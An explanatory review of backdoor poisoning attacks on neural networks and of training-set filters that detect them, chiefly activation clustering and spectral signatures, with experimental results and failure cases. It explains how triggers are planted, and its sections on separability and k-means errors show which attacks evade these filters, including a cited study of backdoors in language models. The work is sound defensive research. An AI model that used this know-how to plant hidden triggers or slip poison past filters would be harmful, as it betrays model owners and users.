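# Detecting poisoned training examples through activation clustering and spectral signatures

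## Backdoor poisoning and the cleaning of a training set

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on all other inputs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding a fairly small number of altered examples to it. Research on such attacks against deep neural networks dates from 2017, and by 2018 two groups had proposed defences that follow the same steps. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, examines how the model represents each training example, removes the examples whose representations stand out, and trains again. The removal step is called sanitization.

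### A sticker on a stop sign

Much of the later literature repeats an example from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu et al. copied images of stop signs from the training set of a system that recognises American traffic signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and each altered copy is a poisoned example. Because the square always came with the same label, the network learned it as a cue for that label, and it classified about 90% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu et al. also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

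On ordinary signs, the same network reached an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data. Routine testing misses the attack because developers measure accuracy on held-out images, and none of those images has the sticker on it. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. Older poisoning attacks aimed to make a model worse in general, which a validation set exposes. Exposing a backdoor requires test images that include the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

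### Who controls what

In *BadNets*, a customer outsources training to an attacker, who returns a corrupted network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control and distinguishes it from partial control, in which the attacker can tamper with the data, and perhaps the labels, but someone else trains the model. Filtering the training set helps only under partial control, because under full control the customer has no say in the training.

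An attacker can do damage with only partial control of the training set. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add examples. About 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 gave the attacker a success rate above 90%.

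The two papers that introduced this family of defences make similar assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversary, such as a dishonest crowdworker or a compromised data source, who can alter some fraction of the training examples and their labels but cannot touch the training process or the final model. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm. The defender holds all the data and can train as many models as their computing resources allow, but does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the data is poisoned at all. Some later methods also give the defender a small set of verified clean examples, which the two original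 methods do not require.

### The attacks that serve as test cases

Researchers test filters against a fairly stable set of attacks, which differ in the trigger, the labels and the inputs the trigger is meant to affect.

The simplest trigger is the BadNets patch, a fixed block of pixels, such as a small white square in the lower right corner, that replaces the original pixels. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the blended trigger, which mixes a pattern faintly into the image. If x is the original pixel and v is the trigger's pixel, the new pixel is λv + (1 − λ)x, so at λ = 0.2 the trigger has a weight of one fifth. With both kinds of trigger, every poisoned image carries the same pattern.

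Three later attacks make the change depend on the image:

- In the attack usually called Dynamic, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a second neural network generates a separate trigger for every image, and the training penalises triggers that also work on other images.
- ISSBA comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. It borrows from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in pictures: an encoder network hides a short string in each image as invisible noise, and the noise differs from image to image.
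- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image very slightly. One fixed warp serves for all images, so the trigger itself is constant, though the pixels that change depend on the picture.

The original versions of the Dynamic and WaNet attacks assume that the attacker controls the training. Researchers who want to test a data filter on them must first adapt them to plant the backdoor through altered images and labels alone.

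The attacks described so far are all dirty-label attacks in their standard form. A stop sign, for example, is labeled "speed limit", which a person looking at the image would notice. Clean-label attacks poison only images whose labels look correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) built such attacks by making the images harder to classify, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), dirty-label poisons are often the easiest kind for filters that inspect representations, so success against them is weak evidence that a filter will catch other kinds. Source-specific attacks restrict the trigger to inputs from one chosen class. For example, a sticker makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but is not supposed to affect how it classifies a yield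 sign.

### The shared pipeline

Most of the detectors in this family follow the same sequence and differ mainly in the fourth step.

1. The defender trains a base model on the whole untrusted set, poison included. This model will usually contain the backdoor, and the defender does not intend to deploy it.
2. The defender runs every training example through the base model and records its representation, the activations of one late layer. In the small digit network of Gu and colleagues, the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so each image becomes a list of 512 numbers.
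3. The defender groups the representations by label, because an image of a cat should differ from an image of a truck and that difference is of no interest here.
4. Within each group, the detector gives every example a score, or sorts the examples into clusters.
5. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, or the suspicious cluster.
6. The defender trains a new model on what remains. Tran and colleagues start it from fresh random weights, so that nothing of the first model carries over.

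The procedure requires at least one extra round of training. It also assumes latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples within the target class occupy distinguishable regions of the representation space.

A two-dimensional example shows what the scoring step detects. In a layer with only two neurons, each image in the target class can be plotted as a point, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Suppose the clean images form a round cloud centred on zero, with a variance (the average squared distance from the centre along a given direction) of 1 in every direction. Suppose also that 5% of the images in the class are poisoned and form an equally tight cloud centred six units to the right.

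The mean, or average position of all the points, shifts only 0.3 units to the right. The covariance matrix changes much more. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. The horizontal variance rises from 1 to about 2.7, while the vertical variance stays at 1. The principal direction, the line along which the points vary most, is therefore horizontal and runs from the clean cloud towards the poisoned one. A defender who doesn't know where the poison lies can still compute that line and measure how far each point sits from the mean along it. The poisoned points lie about 5.7 units away, and a typical clean point about 1.

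Simple changes to this example can make detection fail. If the poisoned cloud is two units away instead of six, the horizontal variance rises only to about 1.2 and the two clouds overlap. If the poisoned cloud stays six units away but the clean cloud is stretched vertically until its variance in that direction is 4, the principal direction becomes vertical. The poisoned points lie at an ordinary height, so the score misses them even though they are still well separated from the clean points. Much of the later work on detectors addresses one of these two problems.

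### Measures

Turner and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because they would count as successes even with no backdoor present. A model without a backdoor can still have a rate above zero. In one test by Tran and colleagues, a network trained on clean data misclassified 8.0% of the triggered images into the target class, so the 8.3% that remained after cleaning amounts to complete removal of the backdoor.

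The filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false-removal rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Papers name these rates differently. Guo and colleagues, for instance, use a true positive rate, which is the detection rate, and a true negative rate, which is one minus the false-removal rate.

The size of an attack is often confusing because researchers measure it with two different fractions. The class-level fraction, here called the poison fraction and written ε, is the share of poisoned examples among all those with the target label. The dataset-level fraction is their share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. If 250 images in one class are poisoned, that is 5% of the class and 0.5% of the dataset. Some papers, including that of Tran and colleagues,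 instead add the 250 to a full class, so the exact share is 250 in 5,250, or 4.8%. The clean-label attack *Narcissus* (2022) needs only 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a dataset with as many classes and images as CIFAR-10.

With more classes, the gap between the poisoned fraction of the whole training set and that of the target class grows much larger. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of a training set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, with 500 images per class. This put 10,000 poisoned images under one label with at most 500 clean ones, so roughly 95% of the target class was poison. Some detectors look for a suspicious minority within each class, but here the poisoned images are the majority. Comparing results across papers therefore first requires knowing which fraction each figure refers to.

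Now take the CIFAR-10 case with 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, and a filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false-removal rate of 5%. The defender does not know the target class and has to run the filter on all ten. The expected numbers, hence the halves, are these:

| | Clean images | Poisoned images | Clean images removed | Poisoned images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | 4,750 | 250 | 237.5 | 237.5 |
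| Nine other classes | 45,000 | 0 | 2,250 | 0 |
| Whole dataset | 49,750 | 250 | 2,487.5 | 237.5 |

The filter discards about 2,725 images, fewer than one in eleven of which are poisoned. About half the images it removes from the target class are poisoned, and nearly all the clean images it discards come from the nine classes that contain no poison. A better detection rate would barely raise the poisoned share of discarded images, because the filter could catch at most another dozen. Lowering the false-removal rate or identifying the target class would raise that share substantially.

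Some filters fix the number of removals in advance. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class. If that number is 250, the filter removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 across ten classes. At least 3,500 of those are clean, even if the filter catches every poisoned image.

The dozen poisons that get through may or may not be enough to keep the backdoor working. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the attack success rate after retraining fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. But that attack used a small, plain mark and had only partly succeeded before filtering. The roughly 50 images that were enough to attack the face-recognition system made up less than 0.01% of its training set, so leaving only a few poisons does not guarantee safety. Researchers should therefore report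 the retrained model's attack success rate alongside the detection rate. They can measure both because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender with a real dataset can measure neither and has to choose a filter and its threshold based on other people's experiments.

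## Why poisoned examples stand apart in a trained network

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines latent separability more precisely. In the base model's representation space, the training examples labelled with the target class must form two clusters, one poisoned and one clean, and each other class must form a single cluster.

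A filter needs the target class to split into two groups and clean classes not to, because it first has to find the target class by looking for such a split. If a clean class also splits, for example because the label "dog" covers both close-up portraits and distant dogs on lawns, the filter may discard half of that class.

Qi and colleagues tested the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters on CIFAR-10, using six attacks with 150 poisoned images each. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each example, a is the mean distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the mean distance to the members of the other group. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over the examples. It is close to 1 when the groups lie far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. They computed it for the true division into poisoned and clean examples, which a defender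 would not know, and it ranged from 0.26 for the blended trigger to 0.47 for the BadNets patch. Plots for WaNet and two other attacks, with 2% of the whole dataset poisoned, also showed clusters. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a defence that still relies on the assumption, using two latent clusters to split the target class.

### Amplified triggers and separate shortcuts

Tran and colleagues proposed that poisoned examples stand apart because training amplifies the network's response to the trigger. Suppose a picture of a car contains the trigger and is labeled "cat". The wheels and windows are evidence for "car", so the network can fit the label only if the trigger outweighs them. Training strengthens the response to the trigger until it does. Pictures of real cats produce no such response, so the activations for the poisoned cars end up some distance from those for real cats.

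Their measurements fit this account. When they added poisoned cars to the cat class, the length of the mean representation hardly changed (from 89.4 to 89.7), but the largest singular value, which reflects the spread along the principal direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second and third largest values after poisoning, 1,031 and 914, were close to the largest and second largest before it, 1,017 and 892. Planes labelled "bird" produced the same pattern. The poison seems to have added one strong new direction and left the ordinary variation among cats or birds roughly unchanged.

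Qi and colleagues add an explanation based on shortcuts. A trigger usually has little to do with the features that distinguish cats from cars, so the network can fit the poisoned images with a separate rule that depends only on the trigger. In effect, it learns two unrelated tasks, and nothing in training pushes it to represent their inputs similarly.

The two explanations are compatible, and Qi and colleagues present both as heuristics. Clean-label attacks allow a rough comparison, because the image's content already agrees with the label and the trigger should have less to overrule. Yet the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues had a silhouette score of 0.40, well above the blended trigger's 0.26. The shortcut explanation accounts for this more easily, since Turner and colleagues had made the content hard for the network to use. The other explanation could still fit, though, because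 altering an image in this way may also add features of other classes, which the trigger would then have to overrule.

Neither explanation guarantees that poisoned examples will separate from clean ones. The final layer can score both poisoned cars and real cats highest for "cat" even when their representations lie in the same region. Some later attacks push the two groups together by manipulating only the training data. An attacker who runs the training has far more freedom. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoored models that look exactly like those an honest trainer would produce.

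### What the separation depends on

Under either explanation, the gap appears only as the model learns the trigger, but it can appear before the attack works reliably. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports experiments on language models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. When the attack succeeded 63% of the time, the trigger had already altered the internal vectors for all 200 triggered inputs, including the 74 that the model still answered correctly.

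Further training made the backdoor harder to find in one of these experiments. A spectral score, which measures inputs along the principal direction, at first separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of 0.992. (The AUC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) Once training had fully converged, the AUC fell to 0.587 because the principal direction now followed the difference between the clean classes. A linear classifier trained on examples labeled as triggered or clean still reached an AUC of 1.0. Two groups can therefore be perfectly separable even when a defender without such labels cannot find the boundary.

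The choice of layer matters too. Tran and colleagues succeeded with many of their network's later layers, and removed the most poison, on average, with the second-to-last residual unit, a small block of layers. The same scores failed when computed on raw pixels.

More poisoned examples usually make the cluster easier to find. The table gives results from Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the share of poisoned images that activation clustering removed.

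| Attack | Silhouette score with 150 poisoned images | Removed, 150 poisoned images | Removed, 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 30.6% | 95.7% |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 0.40 | 33.3% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 0% | 85.3% |

The 33.3% probably means that the filter caught everything in one run and nothing in the other two. ISSBA is unusual because its silhouette score is almost the same as that of the clean-label attack, yet clustering found none of its poison at either dose. When the dose doubled, the share of ISSBA poison removed by the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues fell from 63.5% to 19.3%. A silhouette score computed with knowledge of which examples are poisoned is therefore a poor guide to what a filter will find without that knowledge.

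Qi and colleagues found that data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of images during training, could also affect detection significantly. They therefore trained base models with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the defence. Their figures are upper bounds, since a defender cannot know which setting will work. Augmentation seems to help in at least one case. Earlier work had reported that a source-specific attack reduces the separation between poisoned and clean examples, but Qi and colleagues still saw a notable gap when they trained the base model with standard augmentation.

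Results from CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to other data. SPECTRE, a spectral filter with a more robust estimate of the covariance, removed at least 96% of the poison in all six attacks on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, it removed all of the BadNets poison but none from the blended, Dynamic or source-specific attacks. Some of these failures probably happened because SPECTRE chose the wrong class, not because clusters overlapped. It filters only the class it ranks as most suspicious, and activation clustering removed 84.8% of the same blended poison. In speech models, poisoned examples sometimes do seem to lack separation. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) tested activation clustering on multitask speech language models, and under one attack the poisoned samples formed no visible cluster within the target class.

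### When an ordinary feature works as a trigger

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisoned examples are outliers. Treating them as outliers comes from robust statistics, where one assumes that most of the data follows a distribution of known shape and searches for points that do not fit. Nobody knows the shape of the distribution for natural images, and the researchers argue that without this knowledge a defender cannot tell a trigger from a feature that is just rare.

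In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and kept the correct labels. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when a hat was added to a person or object in another picture. Features that nobody planted can act as triggers too. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model classify it as "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, antlers push images of other animals towards "deer". A filter that removes every feature of this kind would also remove features that the model ought to learn.

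Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that attackers can exploit each assumption. For instance, some defences assume a small trigger, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones, which a suitable clean-label attack can violate. The argument rests on examples and on the lack of a model of natural images. It does not prove that filters fail in practice, and some triggers, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, remain easy to find.

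Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched systematically for accidental triggers. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 of them for images, and used optimisation to search for a fixed transformation that would make a model assign many inputs to a chosen class. The search penalised large changes, and a trigger counted only if it was no larger than the comparable trigger in a deliberate attack. They found 315 such backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the model assign 93.8% of the validation images to the chosen class.

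Pasting half of another picture over an image unsurprisingly worked almost every time, while WaNet-style warping succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average. But many of the triggers carried over between models. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures, where most still succeeded more than 70% of the time. They take this as a sign that the main cause is the training data the models share.

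They then applied activation clustering to the ImageNet models. For each label, they compared a set of clean validation images with a set that also included images carrying a natural trigger. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than contaminated ones. This test differs from filtering a poisoned training set because the models had never trained on the triggered images, so nothing in training would have led them to develop a separate response to those images. Still, the result shows that a trigger built from features the model already uses may not produce a second cluster. An attacker who finds such a trigger doesn't need to poison the training data, so cleaning that data won't stop the attack.

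Deliberate attacks can produce the same overlap. Chen and colleagues suggested treating a class as poisoned if its silhouette score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) reports a backdoor in malware classifiers whose scores were close to that threshold with or without poison, so activation clustering wrongly flagged two clean models. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) hides the trigger in an image's frequency components. All ten classes scored between 0.307 and 0.343, so the threshold would flag every class, and ranking them by score would do little to identify the poisoned one.

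### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues replace latent separability with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The margin is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. A working backdoor must have high strength at some value of k, because the margin on examples with the trigger is low without poison and high with it. The researchers argue that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and that a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one.

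The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the detector works with groups of examples:

1. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and records the margin of each on every example.
2. For each example z, it fits a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin on z from which training examples were in the subset. Every training example receives a weight for its effect on z.
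3. It searches for a group whose members raise one another's margins much more than outsiders do. The strength of a group is roughly the average weight that its members receive from one another, minus the average weight they receive from everyone else.
4. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so the detector runs a greedy search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Examples that keep turning up in the results get high scores, and the defender removes them.

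Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, half dirty-label and half clean-label, and usually removed the top 10% of examples. Without a filter, the backdoored models classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. After filtering this way and retraining, the models classified between 83.1% and 85.1% correctly in every setting. In the four dirty-label settings, activation clustering barely changed accuracy on triggered images, while the spectral filter raised it to 78.2% in one setting and to at most 31.0% in the other three.

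The method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points and required training 100,000 models per setting. Inverse self-paced learning, a rival method that examines behaviour during training, lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It restored accuracy on triggered images to above 85% in six of the settings, but only to 71.3% in its worst.

The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one heavily poisoned setting. Random halves of the data contained so many poisoned images that the model had already learned the trigger fully, and adding another made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUC for identifying the poison was 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. A backdoor's strength must be high at some number of poisoned examples, but a defender has to guess that number. The researchers could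 tell that their first guess was wrong because they knew which images were poisoned.

A defence can also create the separation during training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that steers poisoned and clean features into different branches of the network. It cut the success rate from 80.8% to 1.9% against an attack designed to make the two kinds of feature alike. However, that attack depended on a special training objective, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot impose.

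## Activation clustering

Activation clustering sorts the representations of each class into two groups and then tests whether either group is poison. Chen and colleagues presented it as the first way to find backdoor poison without any verified data. They also released it through IBM's open-source library, which *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents. Later papers on attacks and defences routinely use the method as a baseline.

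### From activations to two clusters

Activation clustering follows the shared pipeline and takes its representations from the last hidden layer. Earlier layers respond to simple visual features that are little help in detecting poison. Chen and colleagues found that leaving those layers out improved detection on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Within each class, the defender first reduces the number of dimensions in the vectors, because distances are less informative in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which rewrites each vector as a few components that are as statistically independent as possible. They kept ten components, though six or fourteen gave roughly the same results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, worked less well.

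The last step is k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy.

K-means with k = 2 always returns two clusters, so it splits a class, often roughly in half, even if every image in it is clean. The defender therefore can't tell from the clustering alone whether a class contains poison, and must decide that in a separate step.

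### Three tests for a cluster

The test that requires the most computation is exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. Let l be the number of these examples that the new model assigns to their given label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as clean if l/p is above a threshold T, and as poison if it is below. The recommended threshold is 1. Suppose a cluster contains 100 images labelled "speed limit", and the new model classifies 90 as stop signs and 2 as speed-limit signs. The ratio is about 0.02, so the cluster counts as poison, and the 90 stop-sign classifications show that the images came from the stop-sign class.

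Comparing the sizes of the clusters is a test that needs less computation. K-means tended to split clean classes into roughly equal halves, but it put poisoned and clean examples into different clusters more than 99% of the time. A defender who believes that no more than 20% of a class can be poisoned would therefore treat any cluster with less than 20% of the class as poison. *Jigsaw Puzzle* reports that the code Chen and colleagues released uses a limit of 35%.

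In the third test, the defender computes the silhouette score of the two clusters and treats the smaller cluster as poison if the score is above a threshold. The range of 0.10 to 0.15 mentioned earlier is meant for defenders who have no clean data for calibrating the threshold.

They compared the tests on ten classes (seven of digits, two of traffic signs and one of film reviews), each with and without poison.

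| Measure | Poisoned classes | The same classes without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio l/p | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only the reclassification ratio clearly separates poisoned classes from clean ones. The cluster size ranges almost meet, and the 35% limit would flag two of the clean classes. The silhouette scores overlap, and the warning sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. A silhouette threshold of 0.15 would miss three of the ten poisoned classes, while 0.10 would flag three clean ones and still miss the poisoned warning sign class. Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best automatic test and used it in their main experiments.

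They also suggested that a person look at each suspicious cluster before removing it. For images, a mosaic of small thumbnails is enough. One mosaic, made from a cluster labelled "speed limit", showed only stop signs with a sticker on them.

### Digits, traffic signs and film reviews

In the digit experiments, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned image was labeled as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. Applying the same clustering to raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, while a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 90% of the time. With 33% of the data poisoned, clustering raw pixels reached 90.8%, so using the trained network's activations helped more at the lower poisoning rate.

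The traffic signs came from LISA, a collection of video frames taken from a moving car. Chen and colleagues added images of stop signs with a sticker to the speed-limit class, and the method identified every poisoned image when the poison fraction was 15% or 33%. They couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less, so the sign experiments don't measure detection at lower fractions.

For text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The negative class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the method again made no mistakes. A topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together, showed the signature in the smaller cluster alongside "good" and "fun", words that would not normally dominate negative reviews. Later text defences cluster other kinds of representation.

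To see whether natural subgroups within a class would mislead k-means, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. It also made no mistakes on warning signs, a varied class that includes pedestrian crossings and traffic lights, when the poison came from both stop signs and speed-limit signs.

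Their explanation is that the network must distinguish 4s from 7s but need not distinguish 7s from 8s when both have the same label. A plot of the activations was consistent with this. The poisoned digits lay close to real 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another. However, the images were simple and a fairly large share of them were poisoned, and natural subgroups caused more problems in later work.

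As an alternative to deleting the poisoned images and retraining from scratch, Chen and colleagues tried relabelling them with their source class and continuing to train the existing model on those images alone. This took 14 epochs (passes through the training data), whereas training from scratch on the full dataset took 80. The test error on a mixture of clean and poisoned digits fell from 31–35% in each class to at most 1.6%. Relabelling is riskier than deletion if the cluster also contains clean images, because it gives those images the wrong label.

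### When k-means makes the wrong split

K-means looks for clusters that minimise the average squared distance between each point and its cluster centre. If a group makes up a share ε of the class and its mean lies a distance d from the mean of the rest, putting it in its own cluster lowers that average by ε(1 − ε)d². ε(1 − ε) is largest when the group is half the class and shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, so a small group has to lie much further from the rest than a large one for k-means to separate it.

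In the earlier example, the clean cloud is round with a variance of 1 in each direction, and the 5% poison sits six units away. Separating the poison lowers the average squared distance by 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or 1.71. Cutting through the middle of the clean cloud lowers it by about 1.1 at best, so k-means isolates the poison. With only 1% poison, separating it lowers the average by 0.36, less than the roughly 0.7 from cutting through the clean cloud. The best split then runs through the clean images and produces two clusters of about the same size, so the class passes the size test as clean.

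Natural subgroups can do the same. If 30% of the class forms a subgroup only three units from the rest, separating it lowers the average by 0.3 × 0.7 × 9 = 1.89, slightly more than separating the 5% of poison would. A filter with a 35% limit would then delete the harmless subgroup and keep the poison.

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) tested activation clustering on MNIST at 16 poison fractions between zero and 55% of the target class. It worked well between 20% and 30% but failed below 10%. Against a small patch, it detected 9.9% of the poisoned images at a fraction of 5% and none at 2.5%. Above 50%, it flagged the clean images instead, because the poisoned images formed the larger cluster. The lower limit varies, though. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Qi and colleagues, clustering removed all 150 BadNets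 images, about 3% of the class, presumably because the patch moved their activations far enough from those of the clean images.

Guo and colleagues set the size limit using clean data, aiming for a false-removal rate of 5%. Any class with a poison fraction above the limit passed as clean, even when k-means had separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. They found no single limit that worked at every poison fraction.

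An experiment in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows how abrupt this failure can be. It used PCA and the 35% limit against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, with five training runs per setting. The first column gives the poisoned share of the whole dataset, and the second follows from the class sizes.

| Share of dataset poisoned | Poison fraction in the target class | Detection rate |
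|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |

At 5%, the poison was just under the limit. At 10%, the filter flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered test images. Tamang attributes the filter's failure to the limit but did not check whether the clusters had separated the poison from the clean images. On small chest X-rays, where the poison fraction stayed at or below 28%, the same filter caught at least 99.5% of the poison on average.

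Five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 differed only in their random seed. Three flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. Tamang suggests that natural subgroups or near-duplicate images may be the cause but has not confirmed an explanation. A defender who trains the base model only once could easily mistake such false positives for an attack.

### Other ways to cluster

Several variants still group examples by class but replace k-means, the test, or both. According to the 2021 survey by Guo and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues found that k-means separates visible triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but struggles with subtler ones. Their alternative, cluster impurity, fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds that can differ in size and shape. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clouds determines how many the model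 uses. According to *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the method uses the activations without first reducing their dimensions.

Cluster impurity tests a cluster by blurring its images and counting how many change their predicted class. Blurring should destroy the trigger, so that the network classifies a poisoned stop sign as a stop sign again. Since this test ignores cluster size, it can work even when most of the class is poisoned. But it fails if the trigger survives blurring, or if the image's content already matches its label. In the 2023 MNIST tests, its AUC was 0.964 against a small patch, 0.178 against a smooth brightness ramp and 0.488 against a clean-label attack.

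In 2023, Guo, Tondi and Barni proposed CCA-UD, which uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions without needing a preset number of clusters. DBSCAN handles clusters of very different sizes better than k-means does. Chen and colleagues had tried DBSCAN and preferred k-means, but they tested poison fractions of about 10% and above, which suit k-means better.

CCA-UD then checks whether a cluster behaves like a trigger:

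1. It computes the cluster's mean representation and subtracts the mean of a few verified clean images from the same class.
2. It adds the difference to the representations of clean images from other classes.
3. If the network now assigns many of those images to the suspect class, the cluster counts as poison.

A harmless subgroup should not cause such errors even if it forms a clear cluster. Averaged over the poison fractions, CCA-UD had an AUC of at least 0.981 against each of the three MNIST attacks, while activation clustering's AUC ranged from 0.728 to 0.785. However, CCA-UD requires a clean reference set.

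Two methods from 2026 stay closer to the original. One of them, *FL-PBM*, is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to each class and keeps the larger cluster, so it still relies on clean examples being the majority in each class.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, study a model that learns a series of tasks. They cluster the features of a frozen network pretrained on other images and keep the more spread-out cluster rather than the larger one, because they expect a shared trigger to make poisoned images resemble each other. If the smaller cluster holds more than 35% of a class, they don't filter the class unless it has more than 1.5 times as many examples as the median class. That exception would apply to Tamang's failed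 run, where relabelled images had increased the target class to 10,000 while the other classes averaged about 4,400.

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this purification step alone left an attack success rate of 3.22% but a clean accuracy of only 55.68%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the removal of harmless but difficult images, and accuracy rose above 90% once they trained for longer and returned some of the removed images with corrected labels. However, a version with clustering but no relabelling reached 91.36% in a separate experiment in the same paper, which complicates this explanation.

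### Results as a baseline since 2025

Recent comparisons disagree sharply about how well the original method works. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, reports detection scores between 0.983 and 0.999 for activation clustering against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. One of the four is the blended attack, but in the smallest CIFAR-10 test by Qi and colleagues, activation clustering missed all of that attack's poisoned examples.

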